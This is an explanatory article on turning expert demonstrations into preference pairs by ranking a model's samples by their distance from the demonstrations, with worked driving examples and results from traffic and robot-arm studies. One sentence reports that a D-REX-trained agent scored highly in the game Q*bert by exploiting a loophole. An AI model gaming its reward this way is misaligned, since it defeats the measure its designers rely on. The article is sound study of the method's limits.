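# Ranking a model's outputs by their similarity to expert demonstrations

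## What it means to rank a model's outputs by their closeness to demonstrations

Preference training improves a machine-learning model using pairs of outputs in which one is marked as better, whereas ordinary training uses single correct answers. People usually choose the better output, but a cheaper variant uses recordings of expert behaviour instead. The model produces several outputs for a situation in which an expert was recorded, and a program measures how much each output differs from the recording. In any pair, the output closer to the recording is treated as the better one. Researchers have tried versions of this on simulated traffic, robot arms and chat models.

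Suppose a car must pass a parked van on a narrow street. In the one recording of a human driver doing this, the car averages 8 metres per second and is 1.2 metres from the van at the closest point. A driving model produces three drives for the same street. Drive A is much like the human one. Drive B rushes through and nearly scrapes the van. Drive C hesitates behind the van, then creeps round it in a wide arc. To compare each drive with the recording, a program adds the difference in average speed to ten times the difference in the smallest gap, so that ten centimetres count as much as one metre per second.

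| Drive | Average speed (m/s) | Smallest gap (m) | Distance from the human drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 8 | 1.2 | 0 |
| A | 7 | 1.1 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| B | 11 | 0.4 | 3 + 8 = 11 |
| C | 2 | 1.4 | 6 + 2 = 8 |

Sorted by distance, A comes first, C second and B last. That order gives three pairs: A over C, A over B, and C over B. Training can use these pairs just as it would use a human judge's verdicts, although nobody has looked at the three drives. The order of B and C depends on the chosen weight of ten. If a metre of gap had counted only as much as one metre per second, B would have scored 3.8 and C 6.2, and B would have ranked above C.

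The human drive is a *demonstration*, a recording of expert behaviour in a given situation. A robot task that a person carried out by remote control is also a demonstration, and so is a written answer to a question. The model's three drives are *samples*. Such a model assigns a probability to each possible next step and draws from those probabilities, so it can produce three different drives on the same street. A sampled sequence of states and actions is also called a rollout. The *starting model* is the model before preference training, usually after it has learned to imitate the demonstrations. Most papers call it the reference model. A *preference pair* is two samples, one of them marked as preferred. Some methods replace one of the samples with a demonstration.

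Speed and gap are *features*, measured properties of a state that a program can use to compare samples with demonstrations. A drive has a speed and a gap at every moment, so the program needs a way to compare whole sequences. One way is to compare their *occupancy measures*. An occupancy measure is the distribution of features over the whole length of a behaviour, ignoring their order. An eight-second drive, measured ten times a second, becomes eighty unordered readings. If speed were the only feature, a driver who brakes before the van and accelerates after it could have the same occupancy measure as one who accelerates towards the van and brakes once past it. Tian and Goel (2025), in *Direct Post-Training Preference Alignment for Multi-Agent Motion Generation Models*, rank simulated traffic by the distance between occupancy measures, using five features that include speed and clearance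 to other road users.

The demonstrations are worth using a second time, after the starting model has learned from them, because imitation leaves gaps. Sun and van der Schaar (2024), in *Inverse-RLignment*, describe two of them for language models. First, during imitation the model learns to predict the expert's next step from the expert's own earlier steps, but in use it has to continue from its own earlier steps, including its mistakes. Second, imitation heavily penalizes a model for giving low probability to something the expert did, but only indirectly for giving some probability to things no expert would do, so the model tends to spread probability over too many outputs. Preference pairs drawn from the model's own samples give feedback on the outputs it produces when it runs on its own.

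The other reason is the time that human ranking takes. Tian and Goel asked five people to rank 500 pairs of simulated traffic scenes by realism. A pair with a single road user took 0.7 seconds on average, and a pair with 80 road users took 42.1 seconds. From these times they estimated that one person would need about 633 days to label the preference data for their experiments. They concede that the timing study was hurried, but even a rough estimate is enough to show that human labeling would be slow.

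### How training uses the pairs

A pair says which of two outputs is better and gives no amount. To learn from it, most methods assume a model of choice named after Bradley and Terry, the statisticians who published it in 1952. Every output has a hidden score *r*, and the probability that a judge prefers A to B is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}}$$

Only the difference between the two scores matters. Equal scores give each output a 50% chance of being preferred, a one-point lead gives the higher-scoring output a 73% chance, and a two-point lead gives it an 88% chance. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the recorded preferences as probable as possible.

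In the older form of preference training, a separate network (the reward model) learns these scores. A second stage then uses reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by the scores, to make the original model produce high-scoring outputs, with a penalty that keeps it from drifting too far from where it started. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed in *Direct Preference Optimization* that a single stage can replace both. For any given scores, one model makes the best compromise between scoring high and staying close to the starting model. Its probability for each output is the starting model's probability, scaled up or down according to the output's score. Rearranging this relation gives the score of an output as the logarithm of the ratio between its new and old probabilities, times a constant that sets the strength of the penalty, plus a term that depends only on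 the situation. Two outputs for the same situation share that last term, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula, leaving only probabilities that the two models can compute.

So no separate reward model is necessary. Training raises the probability of the preferred sample relative to the rejected one, both measured against the starting model, and it has the strongest effect on pairs that the current model still orders wrongly. If training has doubled the probability of drive A and halved that of drive B, then with the constant set to 1, the model's implied chance that A beats B is 80%. The formula depends only on how A's probability changes relative to B's, so it would give the same 80% if A's had stayed the same and B's had fallen to a quarter of its starting value. These methods are commonly called *direct preference methods*. According to *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*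 (2025), removing the reward model and the reinforcement learning makes training much simpler to implement and more stable.

Rafailov and colleagues draw two answers per question from the starting model, have people label them, and train on the labels. A distance-based ranking replaces only the labelling. In the Bradley-Terry model, judges disagree more often the closer two outputs are in quality, so the share of split votes carries information about how close they are. A distance-based ranking loses this information because it always orders a given pair the same way. It places a drive at distance 2.0 above one at 2.1 as consistently as it places one at 2 above one at 11, unless someone discards the close pairs.

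### Other ways to get pairs from demonstrations

The simplest rule is to always rank the demonstration above the model's output. *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024) introduces a method based on this rule, called SPIN. The current model answers each question in a set of demonstrations, then is trained on pairs in which the recorded answer is preferred and its own is rejected. The trained model writes the rejected answers for the next round. In theory, the process stops once the model's answers have the same distribution as the recorded ones. Over successive rounds on 50,000 questions, the average score of a 7-billion-parameter chat model on six standard tests rose from 58.14 to 63.16. Chen and colleagues point out that a fixed set of demonstrations also limits how good the model can become. In the parked van example,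 the rule would rank all three drives below the human one, without distinguishing the good drive A from the near-scrape B.

Sun and van der Schaar compare samples from two models instead of comparing a model's samples with the demonstrations. They tune a model on the demonstrations, then treat its samples as good examples and the initial model's samples as bad ones. An expert and a model differ in many ways unrelated to quality, such as favourite verbs or the layout of an answer, and a network trained to tell them apart may rely on those differences. The tuned and initial models have similar habits because one is derived from the other. Sun and van der Schaar use the examples to train a reward model, rather than in a direct preference method, and the reward model then picks the best of several answers. With GPT-4 as the judge, these answers beat those picked by a reward model trained on human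 preferences in a harmlessness task (42% wins, 23% losses) and did slightly worse in a helpfulness task (32% wins, 38% losses). Tian and Goel object that the approach requires an additional model and doesn't guarantee that every sample from the tuned model is better than every sample from the initial one.

Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, create their pairs by deliberately making a model perform worse. Their method, D-REX, trains a model to copy the demonstrations, then runs it with different shares of its actions replaced by random ones. It ranks runs with less of this noise above runs with more. D-REX learns a reward function from these pairs, then uses reinforcement learning to train a model on that reward. The aim is to outperform the demonstrator, and the trained model beat the best demonstration in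 eight of nine simulated robot and video-game tasks, although in one of the eight, the game Q*bert, it did so through a known loophole that gives almost unlimited points. The method relies on noise making behaviour steadily worse. Brown and colleagues checked this on the same nine tasks and found that performance fell almost steadily as noise increased, but *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) questions whether this holds in more complex domains.

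### What ranking the model's own samples adds

In SPIN, in Sun and van der Schaar's method and in D-REX, the label depends on whether an output came from an expert or a model, a tuned model or an untuned one, or a low-noise run or a noisier one, and not on what the output contains. A distance-based ranking compares the contents, so it can produce pairs that the other methods cannot, such as C over B. Neither drive is what the human did, and both come from the same model under the same conditions, but ranking C above B still teaches the model that timid passing is a smaller fault than nearly hitting the van. A starting model that is already fairly good will produce many samples that differ in this way, and Tian and Goel argue for their method on the grounds that a rule which rejects them all discards this information. When they tested such a rule on their own traffic model, it did worse than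 the ranking.

When both outputs in a pair come from the same model, training also cannot lower its loss by learning to tell the expert's style from the model's. Sun and van der Schaar wanted this property, and in their comparison of methods they credit ordinary human preference data with having it in full, because both answers in that data usually come from the same model too.

However, someone must choose the features and how to combine them, as the weight of ten in the van case suggested, and anything they leave out will be missing from the labels too. If the program does not measure whether the car used its indicator, the model will learn to use it from the pairs only by accident. The ranking is also relative, so the closest of sixty-four bad drives still comes first. And since the demonstration itself is at distance zero, no sample can rank above it, however good. If the demonstration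 driver passed the van too fast, the program still measures every sample against that speed.

### Two studies that recur

Much of the evidence comes from two experiments that differ in almost every respect. Tian and Goel's traffic study uses simulated road scenes of the kind that developers use to test self-driving cars. Given one second of past observations, a model must generate the next eight seconds for all road users in the scene, up to 128, in steps of a tenth of a second. The model is small, with 1 million trainable parameters, and works much like a language model. At each step it picks an acceleration for every road user from a fixed list of 169 options, and that choice becomes part of the input for the next step. Tian and Goel first trained it for 1.2 million steps to imitate the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a large collection of recorded traffic.

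They then drew 64 samples from this starting model for each scene in the training data and ranked them by their distance from the one recording of what really happened. They computed a distance for each road user separately, using optimal transport (the least total cost of moving one distribution onto another), and added up the results. To judge the trained model, they used the realism score from a public benchmark, the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge. The score reflects how probable the recorded scene is, given 32 simulated versions of it. It is calculated differently from the ranking distance, but it relies on the same features and involves no human judges.

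In *Progress-Guided Preference Generation for Aligning Generative Control Policies*, Luu, Ton and colleagues (2026) worked with simulated robot arms on the five tasks of a benchmark called Robomimic. In Lift, the arm picks up a small cube. In Can, it moves a drink can from one bin to another, and in Square, it places a square nut on a rod. In Transport, one arm hands a hammer to another. In Tool Hang, the hardest task, the arm assembles a frame and hangs a wrench on it. For each task, Luu and colleagues trained starting policies (a policy is a model that chooses actions) until they succeeded in about 40% of attempts, then had them make 500 rollouts. They kept about 120 demonstrations per task, and 80 for Tool Hang. Except in Tool Hang, the demonstrations came from human operators of mixed skill, so some were less than expert.

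The traffic study ranks whole rollouts, but Luu and colleagues rank stretches of behaviour. They also judge quality differently, scoring each stretch by how far it advances along a demonstration with the steps in the right order. To measure closeness, they use an encoder, a trained network that turns an image into a list of numbers, to compare the robot's camera view with each moment of the demonstration. Each task has between 10 and 40 demonstrations as references, and a stretch keeps its best score against any of them, so that a robot is not penalised for following one valid strategy instead of another. They draw the stretches from both rollouts and demonstrations, so some pairs compare a demonstration with a sample. They test the trained policies by whether they succeed at the task, over 50 attempts for each of three random seeds. In a further trial, they used a much larger model, GR00T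 N1.7 with 3 billion parameters, on ten household-style tasks with only five demonstrations and 20 rollouts for each.

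## When closeness to a demonstration is evidence of preference

Ranking by distance assumes that the expert acted on preferences, so behaviour close to the expert's should satisfy those preferences better than behaviour far from it. Tian and Goel take this idea from inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer the reward behind observed behaviour. The reward is a number for how good each state is.

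### Matching an expert's features

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, wanted to train a driving program without writing down a reward for good driving. They could drive competently themselves, but doubted that they could state how much a safe following distance should count against speed or frequent lane changes. So they left those weights unknown and assumed only the form of the reward. Each state *s* has *k* features with values between 0 and 1, and the reward is a weighted sum of them:

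$$R(s) = w_1\phi_1(s) + w_2\phi_2(s) + \dots + w_k\phi_k(s)$$

The sizes of the weights add up to at most 1. With a reward of this form, the total for a whole drive depends only on the feature totals. If clearance has a weight of 0.6 and speed a weight of 0.4, the drive earns 0.6 times its summed clearance plus 0.4 times its summed speed. Abbeel and Ng work with expected totals, in which later states count for a little less than earlier ones. Call the list of these totals μ and the expected total reward *V*. For a model π and an expert *E*,

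$$|V(\pi) - V(E)| = |w \cdot (\mu(\pi) - \mu(E))| \le \lVert w \rVert \, \lVert \mu(\pi) - \mu(E) \rVert \le \lVert \mu(\pi) - \mu(E) \rVert$$

The middle step holds because the dot product of two vectors is never more than the product of their lengths, and the last step holds because the length of *w* is at most 1. A model whose feature totals come within 0.1 of the expert's therefore earns a total reward within 0.1 of the expert's, for every permitted set of weights. This works without knowing what the expert cared about, provided that the features cover it. If they leave out part of the reward, the possible extra loss grows in proportion to the largest part left out.

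To find such a model, Abbeel and Ng alternate between guessing a reward and training on it. Their algorithm picks the reward weights under which the expert beats every model found so far by the widest margin, trains a new model on those weights, and repeats until no weights give the expert more than a small margin. The final weights need not be the expert's own. Feature matching reproduces whatever the demonstrator was trying to do, good or bad. In a simulated highway test, one of the two researchers drove for two minutes in each of five styles, and the trained models reproduced all five. In the "nasty" style, which meant hitting as many cars as possible, the demonstrator was colliding with a car about 12% of the time and the trained model about 13%.

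The guarantee also concerns averages, which take many recordings to estimate. Abbeel and Ng's formula gives about 5,300 recordings as sufficient for five features, 95% confidence and an error of a tenth of the largest possible total reward. This is a worst-case figure, and their own driving test needed only one recording per style. Still, the traffic study has only one recording of each scene, and a single drive may differ from the driver's average behavior.

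### A bound for rewards that are not weighted sums

Assuming that the reward is a weighted sum of features is a strong assumption. It means that losing ten centimetres of clearance matters as much at two metres from the van as at twenty centimetres. A weaker assumption is that the reward is Lipschitz with constant *L*, meaning that it changes by at most *L* for each unit of distance between two states' features.

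Under this assumption, the optimal transport distance limits how far a sample's average reward can be from the expert's. Optimal transport pairs the readings from the sample with the readings from the expert's drive so that the average distance within pairs is as small as possible. Call that average *W*. The two rewards in each pair differ by at most *L* times the distance between them, so the averages satisfy

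$$|\bar R(\text{sample}) - \bar R(\text{expert})| \le L \cdot W(\text{sample}, \text{expert})$$

If *L* is 2 and the transport distance is 0.3, the sample's average reward is at most 0.6 below the expert's. *How does Your RL Agent Explore?* (2024) derives this inequality for the occupancy measures of any two models. It is the tightest limit one can find knowing only *L*, because the transport distance equals the largest gap in average reward that a reward with *L* = 1 can produce.

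*Wasserstein Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Xiao, Ziesche and colleagues, 2019) used that fact to connect optimal transport with Abbeel and Ng's approach. A learner who does not know the reward can try to minimise the gap to the expert under the least favourable reward. If the candidates are all the Lipschitz rewards with constant 1, this is the same as minimising the transport distance. The derivation needs a true distance between states, one for which a detour is never shorter than the direct route. Cosine distance, which Tian and Goel mention as a possible cost, does not qualify. It compares only the direction of two lists of features, so the distance is zero between passing at 10 metres per second with a two-metre gap and passing at 5 metres per second with a one-metre gap. Tian and Goel's experiments used a weighted L2 cost, which is based on straight-line distance.

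Because occupancy measures ignore order, the bound covers only rewards that accumulate state by state. It doesn't cover a preference for braking before the van rather than after it, unless some feature records the order of events. *Multi-Task Imitation Learning for Linear Dynamical Systems* (2022) gives a version of the bound for whole trajectories, in which the distance between two runs is the largest gap between them at any one moment. That version can also cover preferences about order, as long as small changes to a run have limited effects on its cost.

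### Why the bound does not give an order

Both results give reason to trust a sample that is very close to the expert's. But a ranking has to compare two samples that are each some distance from the expert's, and the bound is much less useful for that because it limits how much worse than the expert a sample can be but sets no minimum loss for the farther sample.

Suppose each sample has two features: *x*₁, the difference from the expert's gap to the van in metres, and *x*₂, the difference from the expert's speed in metres per second. The expert is at (0, 0), and the true reward is −(10|*x*₁| + |*x*₂|). Sample A, at (0.3, 0), drives at the expert's speed, but its gap is off by 30 centimetres. Sample B, at (0, 0.5), keeps the expert's gap, but its speed is off by half a metre per second. The reward's constant *L* is √101, or about 10.05.

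| Sample | Distance from the expert | Largest loss the bound allows | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | 3.0 | −3 |
| B | 0.5 | 5.0 | −0.5 |

A distance-based ranking places A above B because A is closer to the demonstration, even though A's reward is 2.5 lower. Both samples satisfy the bound. A's reward is below the demonstration's by nearly the most the bound allows at that distance, while B's is only 0.5 below, out of a possible 5.

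The order is right only if the reward falls as this particular distance grows, at least across the samples being compared. If the program measured distance as 10|*x*₁| + |*x*₂|, A would be at 3 and B at 0.5, and the ranking would be correct. A looser condition is enough when two samples are at very different distances. Suppose that each unit of distance lowers the reward by at least *l* and at most *L*. If B is more than *L*/*l* times as far away as A, then B must be worse, because B's smallest possible loss of reward exceeds A's largest. In the example, a unit of distance lowers the reward by between 1 and about 10, depending on the direction, so the order is certain only when one sample is about ten times as far away as the other. Small differences in distance are therefore weak evidence of preference, even when the demonstration is perfect.

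Ranking imperfect samples requires feature weights, because two samples usually have different faults and someone has to decide which fault is worse. Abbeel and Ng could do without weights because a model that matches every feature exactly does as well as the expert under any weights. Tian and Goel chose weights of 10 for collision status, 5 for distance to the road boundary, 2 for clearance to other road users, and 1 each for control effort and speed. These weights amount to a guess about what drivers care about. Tian and Goel concede that the relationship between their score and human preference is "not strictly monotonic" and depends heavily on the features.

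Distance also doesn't show whether a sample is better or worse than the demonstration. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum that favours clearance, and a sample differs from the demonstration only in having more clearance. The sample gets a higher reward than the expert, but it ranks below an exact copy of the demonstration. Every departure from the demonstration is a loss only if the expert did as well as possible in that situation.

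### When the expert is a poor guide

Experts often fall short of that. Suppose the recorded driver misjudges the van and passes it with a gap of 0.4 metres. A sample that leaves 0.3 metres differs from the recording by 0.1 metres, and one that leaves 1 metre differs by 0.6, so the drive that nearly touches the van ranks higher.

Abbeel and Ng don't require a perfect expert. They assume someone who is trying to earn a high reward, "without necessarily succeeding", and they promise only a model about as good as that person. If the starting model is much worse than the expert, most of its samples have much worse faults than the expert's. The robot arms that Luu and colleagues trained initially failed about 60% of their attempts, and a clumsy but successful demonstration is still a useful guide for a robot that drops the can. Imperfect demonstrations become a bigger problem as the model improves,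 since more of its samples will then be better than the demonstration. Having many demonstrations also helps. If some drivers pass too close and others too wide, the mistaken pairs pull the model in opposite directions and partly cancel.

Collecting more demonstrations does not cancel out errors that the experts share. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) points to well-documented ways that people depart from the standard models of a rational agent. People often give too much weight to immediate rewards (hyperbolic discounting), and their choices depend on their attitude to risk. If most drivers squeeze past vans because they are impatient, more recordings will only make that bias look more consistent.

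*Joint Estimation of Expertise and Reward From Human Demonstrations* (Carreno-Medrano, Smith and Kulić, 2020) proposes estimating the demonstrator's skill together with the goal. In its model, a person is more likely to choose actions that serve the goal, and a single number controls how random the choices are. The program searches for the reward weights and randomness that best explain the recorded actions. In simulations, the errors were on average about a hundred times smaller than when the program relied on wrong assumptions about the person's goal and skill. With such an estimate, a narrow gap could count as a slip rather than a preference.

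This works only as far as the model of human error is right. A driver who passes close to the van might be a careful driver who slipped or a skilled one who likes narrow gaps, and the recording alone may not show which. Skalse and Abate cite a proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that when a method learns both a reward and a model of the person's behaviour from one stream of behaviour, preferring simple explanations always leaves some badly wrong solutions. Carreno-Medrano and colleagues narrow the choice by fixing the features in advance, ruling out negative weights and assuming a particular kind of random error. They also define expertise as skill in pursuing one's own objective, so Abbeel and Ng's "nasty" driver could count as a perfect expert.

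Even a flawless demonstration may show only one of several good solutions. For example, a car might be able to pass a traffic island on either side, but the recorded driver goes left. If the features include the car's position, a clean pass on the right is farther from the recording than a pass on the left that clips the kerb. Carreno-Medrano and colleagues describe the same fault in some methods for judging human skill. Those methods assume there is only one expert way to do a task, so they can label people who use other strategies as novices.

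One remedy is to record several demonstrations of the same situation. Another is to compare features that do not depend on which side the driver chooses. If the program measures clearance and speed but not position, a clean pass on the right can be as close to the recording as one on the left. However, the program will then also miss cases where the side matters. Where drivers in similar scenes split evenly between left and right, the mistaken pairs tend to cancel out, as random errors do.

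The expert may also have had limits that the model does not share. A driver who cannot see past a van slows down in case a child steps out. A self-driving car with a sensor on its roof might have a clear view, but a sample that keeps its speed would still rank lower. In inverse reinforcement learning, this is a mistake about the choice set, the options open to the person. Skalse and Abate report that Freedman and colleagues found such mistakes catastrophic in some cases, and that Viano and colleagues studied the related case where the learner's environment responds differently from the expert's.

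How much this matters depends on the purpose. The traffic study aims to simulate human road users, so if human drivers slow down because they can't see, the simulated ones should too. Skalse and Abate similarly distinguish imitation, where inferred preferences only need to help the model imitate, from learning what a person wants, where they must be the person's real preferences. A robot that does the task itself, with better sight or faster joints than its teacher, falls between these cases. For such a robot, it is better to compare features that the teacher's limitation doesn't affect, such as whether the object reached its place, and to leave out speed.

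A milder version of the problem can arise within a single simulated scene. Abbeel and Ng observe that following an expert's exact path would fail on a highway, because the traffic is different each time. The traffic study avoids most of this problem by comparing each rollout with a recording that starts from the same situation. But after a few seconds, a simulated oncoming car may brake where the real one did not, and the recorded driver's action is then no longer the right response. The ranking adds up distances for all road users, so it already favours rollouts in which the others also behave much as they did in the recording.

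### Many rewards fit the same demonstration

Even if the expert is flawless, there is only one good solution and the model shares the expert's limits, the demonstration does not determine the reward. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) called this degeneracy, meaning that any observed behaviour is optimal under a large set of rewards. One of these is a reward of zero everywhere, which makes all behaviour equally good. They suggested choosing a reward that makes the observed behaviour better than the alternatives by as large a margin as possible, but described this as a heuristic.

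The remaining rewards can rank the samples differently. In the parked van example, drive B was fast and nearly scraped the van, while drive C was slow and left plenty of room. One possible reward mostly penalizes small gaps, and another mostly penalizes departures from normal traffic speed. The human drive can be the best available under both, but C scores higher than B under the first and lower under the second. The recording is compatible with either order, and C came out ahead because of the weight of ten in the distance.

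*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) compares how much ambiguity about the reward remains when each kind of data is unlimited. Trajectories from an optimal expert leave more ambiguity than almost any other source in the paper. In states the expert could have reached but never visited, the reward can vary greatly, as long as it doesn't make leaving the expert's path worthwhile. Bad samples tend to pass through these states. By contrast, if people compare short stretches of behaviour and their mistakes follow the Bradley-Terry formula, their choices determine the reward for everything that can happen in the environment.

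Skalse and colleagues also prove that anything computed from data is at least as ambiguous about the reward as the data itself. Converting demonstrations into preference pairs therefore cannot add information about the expert's reward. The pairs have the same format as human judgements, but what they add about B and C comes from the chosen distance.

Ambiguity is harmless if every remaining reward leads to the same result. Skalse and colleagues show that most kinds of data, including demonstrations by an optimal expert, are good enough for finding the best possible behaviour in the environment the data came from. This is the strongest defence of learning from demonstrations, but it weakens when training stops short of the best behaviour. They note that practical algorithms may not find the optimum, so it may be prudent to preserve the order of the imperfect options too. Preference training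 usually ends with an imperfect model, and that order determines whether its remaining faults resemble B's or C's.

More varied demonstrations can reduce the ambiguity. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch showed in 2021, for a model of behaviour that includes some randomness, that a reward is easier to identify from behaviour observed in sufficiently different environments, or with different degrees of concern for the future. A driver on a wide road can pass the van quickly and leave plenty of room, but on a narrow road the driver has to give up speed or clearance, and the choice is evidence of which matters more. With recordings from many streets, a designer could in principle estimate the weights instead of guessing them.

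## Choosing the demonstrations, the samples and the features to compare

Before a program can rank a model's outputs, someone has to choose the demonstrations, the samples to rank and the features to compare. These choices can matter as much as the training. In robot experiments by Luu and colleagues that used the same rollouts and training method throughout, changing how several demonstrations were combined moved the success rate on one task by 19 points, and changing the features moved it by up to 29.

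### One matched recording or a pool

Tian and Goel compare each sample with a recording that starts from the same situation. Their model neither adds nor removes road users, so the program can compare each simulated cyclist with the real one. Any distance between the two comes from what happened after the simulation began, not from a different road layout.

Robot rollouts seldom have a matched demonstration, because the objects start in different places on each attempt. A pool of demonstrations of the same task can be used instead, but the distance then partly reflects the starting positions. If a person picked up a cube on the left of the table and the robot has to pick one up on the right, even a perfect rollout will differ from the demonstration. This matters little when all the rollouts being compared start from the same layout, because the extra distance is similar for each. When the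 layouts differ, a clumsy rollout that started near the demonstrated position can rank above a good one that started farther away. A larger pool is more likely to include a demonstration with a similar starting layout. Measuring the gripper's position relative to the cube instead of the table also helps.

A pool of recordings can also show several good ways to do the task. But then each sample has a distance to each recording, and the program has to reduce these to a single distance.

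### Combining the distances

Averaging, the obvious method, can go badly wrong. Suppose cars can pass a traffic island on either side, and the only feature is the car's sideways position as it reaches the island. Drivers who go left are at −2 metres, those who go right are at +2, and the island is at 0. Three of the four recorded drivers went left.

| Sample | Position (m) | Distances to the four demonstrations | Average | Smallest |
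|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes cleanly on the right | +2 | 4, 4, 4, 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Drives into the island | 0 | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 2 |

By average distance, hitting the island is better than passing it on the less popular side. By smallest distance, the clean pass wins.

Luu and colleagues tested both rules. Their program scores closeness, so the smallest distance corresponds to the highest score against any demonstration. Robots trained with the highest score succeeded in 96.7% of attempts on Lift and 72.0% on Square, compared with 90.7% and 52.7% for those trained with the average score. The gap on Square is far larger than the variation between training runs. They explain the gap much as in the island example, saying that averaging rewards a "blurry" path that perhaps no expert took. Tian, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *What Matters to You?*, also use the best match, comparing each robot rollout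 with the closest of ten demonstrations.

Luu and colleagues look for the best match separately for each stretch of behaviour, whereas earlier methods usually chose one demonstration for the whole run. A robot can then score well on both parts of a task by grasping a can the way one person did and putting it down the way another did. This suits tasks whose parts are fairly independent, but it suits driving less well, because a car that signals left like one driver and then turns right like another could closely match a demonstration in each half.

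The best-match rule also makes each demonstration more important. Averaging partly cancels mistakes in opposite directions, but under the best-match rule one bad demonstration is enough to make a bad sample score well. For example, if one driver in the pool passed the van with a gap of 0.3 metres, a sample that nearly scrapes the van will have a close match.

This may be why Luu and colleagues used only their shortest demonstrations as references: 10 for Lift, 20 for Can and 40 for each of the other three tasks. They give no reason, but a short demonstration probably contains fewer fumbles and second attempts, so length is a simple proxy for skill when operators vary. Short references also save computing time, since a comparison takes longer as either sequence grows. However, choosing by length favours speed and may exclude an operator who slows down to grip carefully. This hardly matters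 for moving a drink can, but with driving demonstrations it would mean picking the fastest drivers.

The robots' success rates rose quickely as the number of references went from one to ten, on both Lift and Square, and levelled off after 10 to 20. This would make sense if each task has a few distinct strategies and a limited range of starting layouts, since another demonstration adds little once the references cover them. Fewer references can still help. With five per task, the GR00T model's average success rate on its ten tasks rose from 50.5% to 72.1%. All of these are tabletop tasks, however. Traffic varies far more, and a pool of 20 drives would contain nothing similar to most of the scenes in the Waymo data. The number of reference answers also matters for a chat model, because two good answers to a question may share few words.

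### How many samples, and how varied

A ranking can only prefer something that is among the samples. If a model does the right thing with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *K* independent samples shows it is

$$1 - (1 - p)^K$$

Tian and Goel drew 64 samples for each scene. With that many samples, a behaviour that the model shows 5% of the time has a 96% chance of appearing at least once. The chance falls to 47% for a behaviour shown 1% of the time, and to 6% for one shown 0.1% of the time. Doubling the number of samples to 128 raises the chance for the 1% behaviour to 72%. Drawing more samples doesn't help if the model never produces the behaviour, and on one GR00T task where none of the 20 rollouts succeeded, training brought no improvement.

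Luu and colleagues found that cutting the number of rollouts from 500 to 125 lowered the success rate modestly, from 72.0% to 65.7% on Square and from 96.7% to 92.3% on Lift. But their starting policies already succeeded in about 40% of attempts, so even 125 rollouts would include around 50 successes. The result is therefore weak evidence about how many samples it takes to find rare behaviour.

A starting policy of that quality is also close to ideal for making comparisons. If a policy succeeds with probability *p*, the share of random pairs with one success and one failure is 2*p*(1 − *p*). This share is 48% at 40% success, just short of the maximum of 50%, but falls below 10% at 95% success. Other pairs can also be useful, since one failed attempt can get further than another. Still, the gains that Luu and colleagues measured may be larger than a policy that rarely fails could achieve.

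Samples that hardly differ produce labels that are mostly noise, because demonstrations vary by chance. Suppose a driver's average speed on a street varies from day to day around 8 metres per second, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Two samples average 7.9 and 8.3. The first is closer to the driver's usual speed, but the second will rank higher if the recording comes from a day when the driver averaged more than 8.1, which happens on 42% of days. If the second sample averages 11 instead, it will rank higher only when the driver averaged more than 9.45, which happens about one day in 500. Adding more nearly identical samples does not fix this, because the program compares all of them with the same recording.

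One way to get more contrast is to train the starting model on varied demonstrations. For its trials on a real robot arm, *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback* (Tian, Wu and colleagues, 2024) trained each starting policy on 100 demonstrations that covered several ways of doing the task. The policy for picking up a cup of water sometimes touched the inside of the cup, but it could also use the handle, which the user preferred. If every demonstration had involved touching the inside, the policy might never have produced a sample that used the handle.

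Another way is to rank some demonstrations alongside the samples, as Luu and colleagues do. To measure how much this contributes, they kept the number of references the same and varied only the number of demonstrations in the data from which the program drew stretches to compare.

| Demonstrations among the behaviour to rank | Lift | Can | Square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 96.7% | 89.3% | 72.0% |
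| 40 | 95.3% | 88.0% | 56.7% |
| None | 32.7% | 64.7% | 51.3% |
| Starting policy, before training | 44.0% | 42.7% | 39.3% |

When the pairs contained only the policy's own rollouts, training still improved the policy on Can and Square, but by much less, and it made the policy worse at Lift, which Luu and colleagues don't explain. Their main results therefore combine the effect of ranking the policy's own attempts with the effect of showing it expert behaviour again as the preferred half of a pair. On Lift, training helped only when the pairs included some demonstrations.

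### Features chosen by hand

Tian and Goel chose features that earlier work on driving had used to describe safety, comfort and progress. Their weights run from 10 for collision status down to 1 for control effort and speed, and can be interpreted only if the units are known. If the weights multiply the feature differences and collision status is 0 or 1, a collision counts as much as a speed error of 10 metres per second when speed is measured in metres per second, but only 10 kilometres per hour when it is measured in kilometres per hour.

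To see how much the choice of features matters, Tian and Goel repeated the ranking and training with one feature at a time. The benchmark's overall realism score combines scores for how the road users move, how they interact and whether they stay on the road. Higher is better in every column.

| Features in the distance | Overall realism | Motion | Interaction | Keeping to the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
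| Before training | 0.721 | 0.417 | 0.778 | 0.815 |
| Collision only | 0.724 | 0.389 | 0.788 | 0.833 |
| Progress (speed) only | 0.710 | 0.421 | 0.760 | 0.812 |
| Comfort (control effort) only | 0.705 | 0.411 | 0.744 | 0.820 |
| All five | 0.739 | 0.415 | 0.786 | 0.867 |

With collision status alone, the model got better at interacting with other road users and worse at moving realistically. With speed alone, the opposite happened. Two of the three incomplete feature sets left the model less realistic overall than before training, which Tian and Goel attribute to more collisions. They suspect that collision status did better on its own because the starting model already drove reasonably well and mainly failed to take collisions into account. If so, the best single feature depends on the starting model's faults.

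Using all five features improved keeping to the road the most, from 0.815 to 0.867. Distance to the road boundary probably accounts for much of that gain, but Tian and Goel did not report a run with that feature alone. They also did not report how much the scores vary between training runs, so the gain of 0.003 from collision status could be chance. The benchmark measures realism using the same five features, which gives the full set an advantage over any subset. The experiment could not have detected a feature that matters to people but is missing from both the distance and the benchmark, such as whether drivers signal.

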